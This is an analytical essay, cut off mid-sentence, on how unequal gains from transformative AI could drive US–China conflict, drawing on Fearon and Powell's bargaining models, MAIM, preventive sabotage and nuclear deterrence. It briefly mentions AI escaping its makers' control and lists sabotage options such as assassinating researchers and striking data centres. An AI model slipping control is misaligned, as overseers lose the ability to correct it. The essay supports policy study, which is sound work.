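# How the Distribution of Benefits from Transformative AI Affects International Conflict

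## What there is to share, and why states fight

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power between states about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its gains may go mostly to the few countries that build it. If one state gains far more from it than the others, which states have a reason to fight, and which to share? Political scientists have a fairly exact theory of when states fight over how to divide something valuable, and much of the debate about AI and war draws on it.

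At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone may download and run are Chinese, and they trail the American models by some months. The United States is therefore the leader (the state ahead in AI), and China is the closest laggard (a state behind the leader). Most other countries are much further behind.

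A state's share of the wealth, its chances in a war, and whether others believe its promises about how it will use its strength can all change independently, but people who argue about the consequences often conflate them. For example, a state can be rich but weak, or strong and generous but still distrusted.

### What a leader can give away

Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to give other states access to AI's gains. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) divide it by stage of production: a leading state can share the inputs to AI, access to the finished systems, or the profits.

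The inputs to AI development, which Dennis and colleagues call development resources, are computing power, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. Several governments could buy chips together and let developers in poorer countries use them, much as states pool money for particle physics at CERN. Or one government could pay those developers' cloud-computing bills. No single input is much use alone, since a warehouse of chips does little for a country with no engineers to program them. These inputs pass on military power more directly than anything else a leader in AI can share. A state that can train its own models can train them for any purpose, and Dennis and colleagues list cyberattacks and biological weapons among their concerns. How much power passes depends on the terms. A provider can monitor rented computing time and cut it off, but it cannot take back what foreign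 engineers have learned.

There are three levels of access to finished AI systems. People can use an application such as a chatbot. Programmers can build on a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model running on its developer's machines. Or they can download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run it themselves. Price alone keeps many people out. Dennis and colleagues calculate that in January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month would have taken at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. The level of access also makes a large military difference. With an API, the developer can refuse dangerous requests and close the account. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and rivals as well as friends can put the model to whatever military use it has.

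The remaining option is to share money. AI companies could pledge a share of any profits above some very high threshold, governments could tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid, or an international fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. These are wealth transfers, which give the laggard money or goods without the technology. They carry no military power in themselves, but Dennis and colleagues point out that the recipient can spend the money on AI resources. It could just as well spend it on missiles. The obstacles they list to such transfers are legal and logistical. Leaving out security is reasonable for the poor countries they mostly have in mind, but security would be a primary concern if the payment went to a rival great power.

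### Why there is nearly always a deal to make

According to the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC 2025), the older explanation for war is that states fight for gain. One side wins territory, markets or a friendlier international order at the other's expense. On that view, a lopsided AI boom looks dangerous because it creates a very large prize.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that this does not address the central puzzle. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome the war would have produced. An explanation of war has to show what prevented them from reaching that agreement.

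His model has two states, A and B, dividing something with a total value of 1, such as land, markets, or the output of the world's best chip factories. Under a peaceful split, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. War costs A a and B b, in the same units as the prize. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers the peaceful split if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which is the same as x being less than p + b.

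So any split that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is better than war for both sides. This interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so the range is not empty as long as war costs anything.

Suppose A would win a war against B six times in ten, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Together they can expect 0.8 from war and 1 from peace, so they have 0.2 to bargain over. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize, and B the rest, leaves both better off than fighting.

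The result rests on three fairly mild assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it exactly. Second, the leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of the same average value (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception). Third, the prize can be divided.

AI could change the costs a and b because they measure the damage of a war relative to the value of winning it. If AI doubled the value of the prize while a war did the same damage as before, each cost would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the range of acceptable deals would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.65. A deal would still be possible, but the negotiators would have half the room for error.

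### Why states miss the deal

Fearon found two good reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach a deal that both prefer, and one that he thought weak.

The first good reason is private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while B, which knows something A does not, puts its own chance at 0.7. A will not accept a share below 0.5 and B will not accept one below 0.6, but those shares add up to 1.1, more than there is to divide. In principle they could tell each other what they know. But each has a reason to lie, because a state that looks stronger gets a better offer, and a reason to keep quiet, because a state that explains how it would win may lose the means of winning.

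In 1904 Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they made no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Telling the Russians this would have achieved nothing, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing the war plan to prove it would have ruined the plan. Similar secrets are easy to keep about AI, since a rival can photograph a data center from orbit but can't tell from the photograph how good the models inside are.

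States that agree on their odds of winning a war can still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. If A does not know how much B would suffer from fighting, A's best demand usually carries some risk of war, because asking for a little less would give up gains that B might well have conceded. B can say that it will fight, but it would say so even if it were bluffing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

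The other good reason is a commitment problem. Even when both sides have all the relevant information, a deal can fail because one side will later have both a reason to break it and the power to do so. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can rely on the other to keep it.

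Suppose striking first raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.75, being struck first lowers it to 0.45, and each side still loses 0.1 from fighting. A will refrain from attacking only if it has at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 of the prize, and B only if A has at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. No share meets both conditions, so no peace is self-enforcing, even though both states would accept a peace that someone else enforced. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thought it more likely that they narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept and make other bargaining problems worse.

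Commitment can also fail when what states are bargaining over makes its owner stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon (1997) analyzed such bargains in general in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Advanced chips and model weights clearly strengthen their owner in this way, while food aid hardly does. Fearon's 1995 article gives a condition: bargaining over such things can end in war only if even the smallest possible transfer makes the odds of victory jump. This matters for how a leader in AI shares, because two states can trade computing time by the hour and watch how the balance of power changes, whereas a set of model weights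 has to be transferred whole.

Fearon thought indivisible stakes were a weak explanation for war. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and no one proposed alternating between the candidates. But states can usually pay cash, bring in other issues, or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and showed that a bargaining range exists even when the stakes are indivisible. The states have trouble holding each other to the bargain, which is again a commitment problem.

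The obvious candidate for an indivisible prize in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning power so great that no other state or group of states can resist or punish its holder. Two rivals cannot divide that advantage, but they could split the wealth that comes with it. The laggard's main worry would then be whether the payments would continue once it can no longer enforce them.

### When wealth and power come apart

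*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) provides a test for which state will demand a new deal, and Powell's book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) has a chapter on the same kind of bargaining. Call A's present share of the benefits q. A state is dissatisfied if it could expect more from a war, after costs, than it has now. For A that means p − a is greater than q, and for B it means 1 − p − b is greater than 1 − q. Because war is costly, at most one of the two states can be dissatisfied at a time.

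In the earlier example, the two states had war costs of 0.1 each. If A holds 0.6 of the benefits and has a 0.6 chance of winning, A could expect 0.5 from a war and B could expect 0.3. Each already has more than that, so neither has a reason to fight. If AI then raises A's chance of winning to 0.9 while the division stays the same, A could expect 0.8 from a war but holds only 0.6. A is now dissatisfied, even though it is the richer and stronger state. B would do worse in a war than before, but its share hasn't changed yet, and it would be happy to keep the current division.

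| A's chance of winning | A's present share | A expects from war | B expects from war | Dissatisfied state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | neither |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | neither |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | B |

In this model, a mismatch between wealth and power gives states a reason for war, but unequal wealth alone does not. If A has nine tenths of the wealth and would win nine wars in ten, B is poor but has no reason to attack.

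The mismatch also determines which side should make a concession. When A's strength exceeds its share, B has to concede, and A, the leader, has no reason to share anything. A has a reason to share when AI has made it rich without making it much stronger, as in the bottom row. There B holds 0.1 and could expect 0.3 from a war, so a transfer of 0.2 would remove its reason to fight. The wealth would have to be something B could take by force, or whose terms B could dictate after winning. An oil field fits that description, but a software company's profits may not if B captured its offices and the war scattered its staff.

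Some writers on international politics hold that states care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a rival, rather than how much they gain overall. In Powell's model, the leader's extra income threatens the laggard once the leader spends it on arms, which changes p, the probability of winning a war.

When both states have full information, even a mismatch between power and benefits ends in a concession. B sees that A could expect 0.8 by fighting, offers 0.8, and keeps 0.2. War becomes possible when B does not know how much A minds the costs of fighting and has to guess the smallest offer A will accept. Powell worked out a case in which each state knows only that the other's cost lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If p is A's power and q is its share of the benefits, the chance of war is |p − q| − |p − q|² until the gap between them reaches one half.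 For larger gaps, the chance stays at one quarter. It is zero when p and q are both 0.6, and 0.3 − 0.09, or 21 percent, when p is 0.9 and q is 0.6.

That figure is an average over the possible costs of war to B. If war would cost B less than 0.4, B concedes nothing and runs a 30 percent risk of attack. If war would cost it 0.6, B raises its offer to 0.7 and runs a 20 percent risk. The 21 percent is not a forecast, because it depends on an invented distribution of costs. The zero is more robust, because it holds whatever the states believe about each other's costs, provided their leaders do not actively like gambling.

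It is less certain how far the risk of war rises with the gap between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits. In an earlier model by Fearon, one state takes what it wants and the other must either fight or accept the loss, and the probability of war does not depend on the balance of power. Powell attributed the difference between his result and Fearon's to how the states bargain in each model. Statistical studies had also disagreed about whether an even or uneven balance of power is safer, and Powell suspected this was because they ignored how the benefits were divided. But he had no good way to measure that division, so the argument that a mismatch raises the risk of war rests more on its logic than on any test.

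It also rests on the assumptions that there are two states, that their odds of winning a war never change, and that concessions make neither side stronger. But a shipment of advanced chips does make its recipient stronger, and AI may bring a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war. The declining side might then consider a preventive attack, one made now because it expects to be weaker later. The rising side might prefer to give away some of its new strength, which Fearon thought could be rational if it averted the attack. In AI, this could be a technology-sharing bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up pursuing the most powerful technology.

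## The case that a large AI lead invites preventive attack

A laggard that is content with its present share may still attack if a power shift is coming, because it can't trust the leader to keep its promises afterwards. Powell (2006) worked out in *War as a Commitment Problem* how large the shift has to be to cause war.

In his model, two states divide a new benefit each period, such as a year's income from AI, and neither can commit to how later benefits will be divided. Either can go to war to secure a share of everything still to come, though the war destroys part of it. To prevent an attack, the leader has to offer the laggard at least as much as the laggard expects from fighting now. The leader can hand over all of the current benefit and promise some of the later ones, but the laggard won't believe a promise that leaves the leader with less than it could by then take by force. If the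 current benefit and the believable promises are together worth less to the laggard than fighting now, the laggard attacks.

Suppose that the benefit is 1 in each period, and that both states value a benefit one period away at 0.9 times as much as one now. The whole stream (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) is then worth 10. A war would cost the laggard 2, and today it has an even chance of winning the whole stream, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If it waits, it gets at most 1 now, and after the shift a leader that bargains hard will offer it only what it could then expect from a war. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 plus 0.9 times the value of fighting after the shift.

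If the laggard's chance of winning will fall to 0.45, fighting later will be worth 2.5, and waiting is worth up to 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, compared with 3 for fighting now. Peace holds, but only if the leader gives the laggard at least three quarters of the current benefit, even though their odds in a war are still even. If the laggard's chance will fall to 0.3, fighting later will be worth only 1 and waiting at most 1.9, so the laggard attacks. It attacks whenever its chance will fall below about 0.42.

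The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. A fall from 0.5 to 0.3 in a single period leads to war. Spreading the same fall over three periods, through 0.43 and 0.35, avoids war because at each step the leader can still offer its rival enough to make waiting worthwhile.

The threshold also depends on how hard the leader bargains after the shift. The leader would lose something by fighting too, so it could credibly promise to let the laggard keep an amount equal to that loss, since taking it by force would gain the leader nothing. Powell's general condition for war assumes the leader makes the most generous promise of this kind. The table compares the two cases, assuming the leader would also lose 2 by fighting.

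| Laggard's chance of winning after the shift | Fighting now | Waiting, if the leader bargains hard | Waiting, if the leader gives all it can credibly promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 | 3.25 | 6.85 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 1.90 | 5.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.80 |

If the leader is generous, war occurs only when the laggard loses almost all its power. This is why so much of the argument about AI concerns a decisive strategic advantage, which would put the laggard in the bottom row. Even in that row the result is close, and it depends on the leader's cost of conquest. If that cost were 3 instead of 2, waiting would be worth 3.7 to the laggard and peace would hold. If AI reduced the cost to almost zero, waiting would be worth only 1, however kind the leader's intentions.

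Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find this so expensive that it prefers to risk a war to eliminate the threat. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead might "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." A state that is behind in an open-ended AI race could face the same choice.

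### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no superpower would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, unopposed. A rival that kept control of it might outmatch everyone else as badly as the conquistadors outmatched the Aztecs, and if the rival lost control, the AI itself would threaten everyone. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. They might covertly spoil training runs or physically damage the data centers and their power supply.

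Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. No superpower makes a bid for dominance, because each knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The researchers believe this roughly describes the current situation, and they want governments to make the standoff more stable.

A laggard that fears conquest might accept a believable promise of restraint or a large enough share of the gains, but neither would reassure a laggard that thinks the leader is about to lose control of its own AI.

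In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the laggard, but notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it can't compete in AI by other means.

The first claim is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. Delaney thinks this is about 70 percent likely. If it is true, he sees about a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If China did so, he sees about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three estimates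 gives about a 25 percent chance that the standoff works as Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

The same figures imply a 42 percent chance that China attacks effectively, and a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. The second figure is the closest to a forecast of war, although it includes cases in which the United States only endures some cyberattacks. All of these estimates are one analyst's judgments.

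Delaney thinks superintelligence would make the commitment problem unusually severe. States normally keep their agreements partly because other states can punish them for cheating. Other states could not punish one with a decisive strategic advantage, so it is hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself in advance. China also knows that the United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests. Delaney considers some ways to make a promise binding, such as building the restraint into the AI itself, but doubts that the United States would accept such tight constraints.

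He also distinguishes an advantage that makes victory certain from one that lets the leader win with few losses. A United States that was sure to win might still leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from its own economic boom, reduce its trade, and perhaps destroy a few of its cities. This matches the bottom row of the table, where the laggard's safety depends entirely on how much the leader would lose by crushing it.

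### Short warning and the logic of sabotage

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, fears that a state in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) might feel compelled to strike a rival on incomplete information. AGI usually means AI that can do most kinds of important intellectual work at least as well as people can. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence, hold military talks and build some confidence in each other, but AI companies regularly gain or lose the lead within weeks or months. In his view, a state might believe it had only weeks or months before a rival could disable its nuclear deterrent, launch an unstoppable cyberattack, or leave it far behind economically.

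If warning is short, the whole shift in power occurs within a single period of Powell's model. The leader could perhaps keep the peace by making concessions if the change were spread over three years, but it has no chance to do so if its rival expects everything to be decided before the next round of talks.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, each country chooses whether to cooperate or sabotage the other's AI. Each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Both would be better off if they both cooperated, which is also when growth is highest.

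Some invented payoffs show why. Suppose that each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the rival sabotages. So both sabotage and get 1 each rather than 3.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which usually encourages cooperation because players can punish cheating later. That threat means little if the cheater might have a wonder weapon by then.

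Cooperation can return in Root's final version, in which shared dangers build up over time, such as terrorists misusing AI, AI systems no longer doing what their makers intend, and dangerous capabilities spreading. In the invented example, suppose that sabotage by either side adds to these dangers and lowers each side's payoff by 2. A lone saboteur now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so neither side has a reason to break a mutual peace. But if both are already sabotaging, each gets −1, and a side that stopped on its own would get −2. Shared danger would therefore make cooperation stable once it existed, but to start cooperating, each side would still need some reason to expect the other to do the same.

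### Whether the laggard would see the shift coming

A state can't attack to prevent a shift that it doesn't expect. Delaney thinks China would probably notice, because its intelligence services are good, American AI companies are poorly protected, and even a very rapid advance to superintelligence would probably take months or years. But he also reports that influential people in China are more skeptical than influential Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. And spies can find out what a model does now much more easily than anyone can predict how its successors will affect the balance of power.

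Early in 2026 Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, described official Chinese thinking in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr found that, on most accounts, Chinese experts saw no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use would count for as much as having the best model. (Mazarr himself doubts that the shift will be sudden.)

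The poor security that would let China see the shift coming may also keep it small. If China can steal American models until late in the race, it may never fall far enough behind to need to attack. A shortage of computing power could, however, stop it making full use of the stolen models. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them. In that case, sabotage would destroy research that China planned to steal.

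It isn't obvious that a clearer view of the leader's progress would make war less likely. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Nuno Monteiro summarizes his work with Alexandre Debs. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments, and seldom from economic growth that would have happened anyway. If rivals can see such an investment perfectly, the state knows they will attack to stop it, so it doesn't invest and peace holds. On Monteiro's account, preventive war over an investment therefore requires uncertainty about whether the state is making it.

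This is close to the reasoning behind MAIM, but AI doesn't fit it well. American companies build data centers mainly to make money, and the military power is partly a by-product. The United States would have to give up much more than a weapons program to reassure China by not investing. AI may therefore be more like economic growth, which can lead to preventive war even when everyone can see the growth happening.

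Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI arrives, when states are most likely to misjudge each other. She thinks a faster race could be safer if governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and the scale of computing. Seeing each other's progress would help if the laggard's fears were exaggerated, but it would make things worse if they were correct. Powell gives the example of Britain in the late 1930s, whose leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly sure that his demands were so great that they would rather fight him than satisfy him.

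Even a laggard that followed events closely would have to decide when to act. Mazarr objects that AI progress has no obvious threshold that would justify starting a war, and that intelligence about it is unlikely to be reliable enough. Delaney accepts that the leader could expand its computing power in steps too small to provoke an attack, but replies that vague limits can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that its aircraft would never be shot down. A laggard could also begin with minor sabotage to show what it won't tolerate.

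Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared that this would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Under MAIM, both sides must be constantly ready to strike first, whereas mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could hope to disarm the other by striking first. Powell's analysis gives a reason to take this fear seriously. When attacking first brings a large advantage, a state that waits hands that advantage to its rival, which is itself a sudden shift in power. The fear of being sabotaged could then cause an attack even if neither side was close to superintelligence.

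### Whether an attack would achieve anything

In Powell's model, a war settles the division of benefits permanently, whereas sabotage may only postpone the problem. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Whichever side reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the other from attacking, so the threat of attack might lead both sides to hurry.

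Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, starting with cyberattacks on training runs and data centers. Next come sabotage by unidentified agents (for example, paying American criminals to cut cables), assassinations of researchers, and conventional missile strikes. The most severe are small nuclear strikes on AI facilities and nuclear explosions high above the country, which would burn out electronics across much of it. He thinks each step up is much less likely than the one before.

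He concedes that the United States might respond by moving its AI development underground or spreading it across many sites. But the work is now concentrated in a fairly small number of large data centers, and moving it would take time that China could use to catch up. China might also corrupt the models themselves, or claim to have done so, so that the American military could no longer trust them. A six-month delay may help a state a great deal if it hopes to close the gap, but very little if it has no hope of doing so and will have to attack again.

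Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that some attacks on AI would be so cheap that a state may attempt them even when they will probably fail. A victim that can't prove who was responsible will also struggle to threaten retaliation. Covert sabotage is therefore much easier to explain as a rational choice than open war.

### Fearon on nuclear weapons

Nuclear retaliation can make a preventive war irrational no matter how bleak the laggard's prospects are. If war cost the laggard 4 instead of 2 in the earlier illustration, fighting now would be worth only 1. As long as the leader handed over the current benefit, waiting would be worth at least as much, so no shift, however large, would justify an attack.

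In a version of Powell's model where states are patient and the laggard makes the offers, a war that destroys a fraction d of the prize breaks out only if the shift in the chance of winning exceeds d / (1 − d). A war that destroyed a tenth of the prize would need a shift of more than 11 percentage points. One that destroyed a third would need a shift of more than 50 points, which is more than a state with an even chance of winning could lose. A nuclear war would surely destroy more than a third. But sabotage might not lead to nuclear war, so a laggard would have to discount that damage by the chance of escalation. This is another reason to expect attacks low on the escalation ladder.

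James Fearon, whose 1995 article is the basis for much of this theory, argues in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone a reason for preventive war against a nuclear power. He accepts the logic of commitment problems but doubts that the shift in power would be large enough.

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. Before they existed, it had to defeat the enemy's army first. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but is quite safe from invasion. The United States, despite its enormous wealth and military superiority, has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon argues that, likewise, a country with immense wealth from AGI and swarms of excellent drones still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

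He compares a conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker, and a government usually cares more about its own survival than a foreign power cares about removing it.

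To escape this, the leader would need to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Destroying them would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles, and hitting them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that no one could rehearse, while the rival put out decoys and disconnected its command systems from outside networks. Fearon thinks stopping the weapons from arriving would be harder still, because even a perfect missile shield would not keep a state from smuggling small bombs into the leader's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

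Fearon allows for an exception if AGI could control the minds of particular people, such as the commanders of nuclear forces. He also complains that if writers may attribute any power they like to AGI, sensible policy discussion is impossible, and the only rational course would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere at once.

Fearon's argument is a strong answer to the fear that a leader in AI could soon conquer China, and Delaney also cites the difficulty of conquest as a reason for China not to expect the worst. But the argument doesn't cover everything a lagging state might care about. Fearon grants that the first state to use AGI well in battle might take territory that its rival does not consider vital, and that better targeting could help China in the opening stages of an attack on Taiwan. The argument also doesn't reassure states without nuclear weapons, though few of them could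 attack the leader anyway.

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can actually do, so a government might strike to prevent a disarming attack that was never technically possible. He adds that a state that leads in AI might attack a laggard to preserve its lead, which is the same commitment problem with the roles reversed.

Fearon thinks a planned preventive attack is unlikely. He worries more about the arms race that would follow if AGI made nuclear forces easier to find, and about a crisis in which each side feared the other was about to strike first. He proposes making those forces harder to destroy, which a state that is behind in AI can do without attacking the leader's data centers.

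## The case that one state's wide lead keeps the peace

Many people who work on AI policy think a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one. A state that is far behind knows it would lose a contest, so it does not start one, but it may do so once it gets close enough to think it might win. On this view, sharing AI with a rival is a mistake even if it makes both countries richer, because it narrows the gap that deterred the rival. A wide lead can also give the leading state time to test its systems properly before using them.

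The claim about war is based on the history of the great powers, while the claim about carelessness comes mostly from mathematical models of races. In these models, the harm is usually an accident that hurts everyone.

### War when a challenger catches up

Organski and Kugler set out the historical case in *The War Ledger* (1980), the best-known test of power transition theory. In their account, the most powerful state builds an international order that suits itself and its friends. Other states grow strong later, and some of them resent their share. A resentful state can do little while it is weak, so war is most likely when it has nearly caught up with the dominant state or is passing it. The theory holds that the United States overtook Britain without a war because the Americans were fairly content with the order Britain had built.

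To test this, Organski and Kugler compared pairs of the strongest powers over successive periods from about 1860, measuring power by national output. They counted two countries as equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger's output.

| Relation between the two powers | Cases without war | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

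Every war among the twenty cases happened while one country was overtaking another, though half of the overtakings were peaceful. Only four cases support the claim that a wide lead is safe, and pairs of countries that were equal and stayed equal also avoided war. The sample is small, and one world war can account for more than one case because each case is a pair of countries.

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found little support for any of the main predictions of power transition theory. Power transitions were very rare and mostly peaceful, and they seldom came from differences in economic growth and more often from war. Lebow and Valentino also reject the theory's starting point because they find that almost no state has ever dominated the others for long enough to arrange the international order to suit itself.

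In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow used data on wars since 1648 and found that rising and dominant powers went to war far more often over their standing than over security or material gain. If that is still true, a wide AI lead could create a risk of conflict, because a country can resent being left behind even when it feels safe.

The choice of measure is another weakness. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article that otherwise defends the theory, concedes that the theory predicts particular conflicts poorly because it relies on broad measures such as GDP. These leave out military doctrine, readiness, and the ability to send forces abroad. GDP also doesn't measure the quality of a country's AI, and whether China ranks ahead of America depends on how GDP is calculated. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy overtook America's in the 2010s, but at market exchange rates it is still well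 behind.

The theory also doesn't explain why grievances would build up until the two states are level. A state that is visibly getting stronger can ask for a little more each year, and the leader has good reason to agree. Parity has no special importance in Powell's bargaining model. If the division of benefits stays fixed, a rise in the challenger's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.4 creates as large a mismatch between power and benefits as a rise from 0.4 to 0.6. To explain war at parity in particular, the theory needs a reason why the leader fails to adjust in time.

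### Whether a leader should mind what others gain

A leading state may dislike helping a rival catch up even if it expects no war. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that states refuse deals that would help a rival more than themselves. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds the difference.

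Suppose that selling advanced chips would be worth 2 to the leader and 3 to the buyer. The leader's satisfaction is then 2 − k, where k is how much it minds each unit by which the buyer gains more. It sells if k is 1 and refuses if k is 3, although the sale would enrich it either way. Grieco expected k to be low between long-standing allies and high between rivals, especially where the gains could turn into military strength. Such a leader would sell AI to a friendly country even if that country gained more, but would refuse the same sale to a rival. A higher price could even out the gains in money, but it would not undo any military advantage the buyer got from the chips.

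In the model Powell published in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), states care only about how much they themselves end up with, but a rival's larger gain still matters because the rival may later use it to attack. This fear can prevent cooperation if the expected losses from fighting are small enough for force to be a real option, but the same deal can go ahead if those losses would be very large.

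In the earlier bargaining model, suppose the chips would raise the laggard's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.4. If war would do the laggard damage worth a tenth of the prize, the sale would raise its expected gain from fighting from 0.2 to 0.3 of the prize, and the leader might have to concede another tenth. If the damage would be worth half of the prize, the laggard could expect a net loss from fighting with or without the chips, so the sale would give it no new leverage.

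Nuclear weapons make all-out war between the United States and China about as destructive as a war can be, so the two should still be able to trade a good deal of AI. Fighting in cyberspace, and perhaps around Taiwan, would do less damage, so the leader has more reason to withhold AI that would help there. By Powell's argument, the leader has almost no reason to refuse AI to a third country that could never attack it, unless that country might pass the technology on.

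*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that the worry fades quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose the leader cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all other states. If the buyer is the only other state, the leader's gain of 2 from the chip sale is 1 less than the buyer's gain of 3, so the leader refuses. If three more states exist but take no part, the average gain of the others falls to 0.75. The leader's gain is now 1.25 above that average, so it sells.

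This offers little reassurance about China, because the leader does not weigh all countries equally and only two are near the frontier of AI. It applies better to third countries. If the United States refuses to supply Indonesia, a Chinese company may supply it instead. Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing AI abroad can win a leading state market share and diplomatic support at its rivals' expense. A leader that worries a great deal about its position relative to China may therefore have more reason to share AI with everyone else.

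### Races in which a close rival breeds carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the clearest mathematical argument for a wide lead. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Failure is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams.

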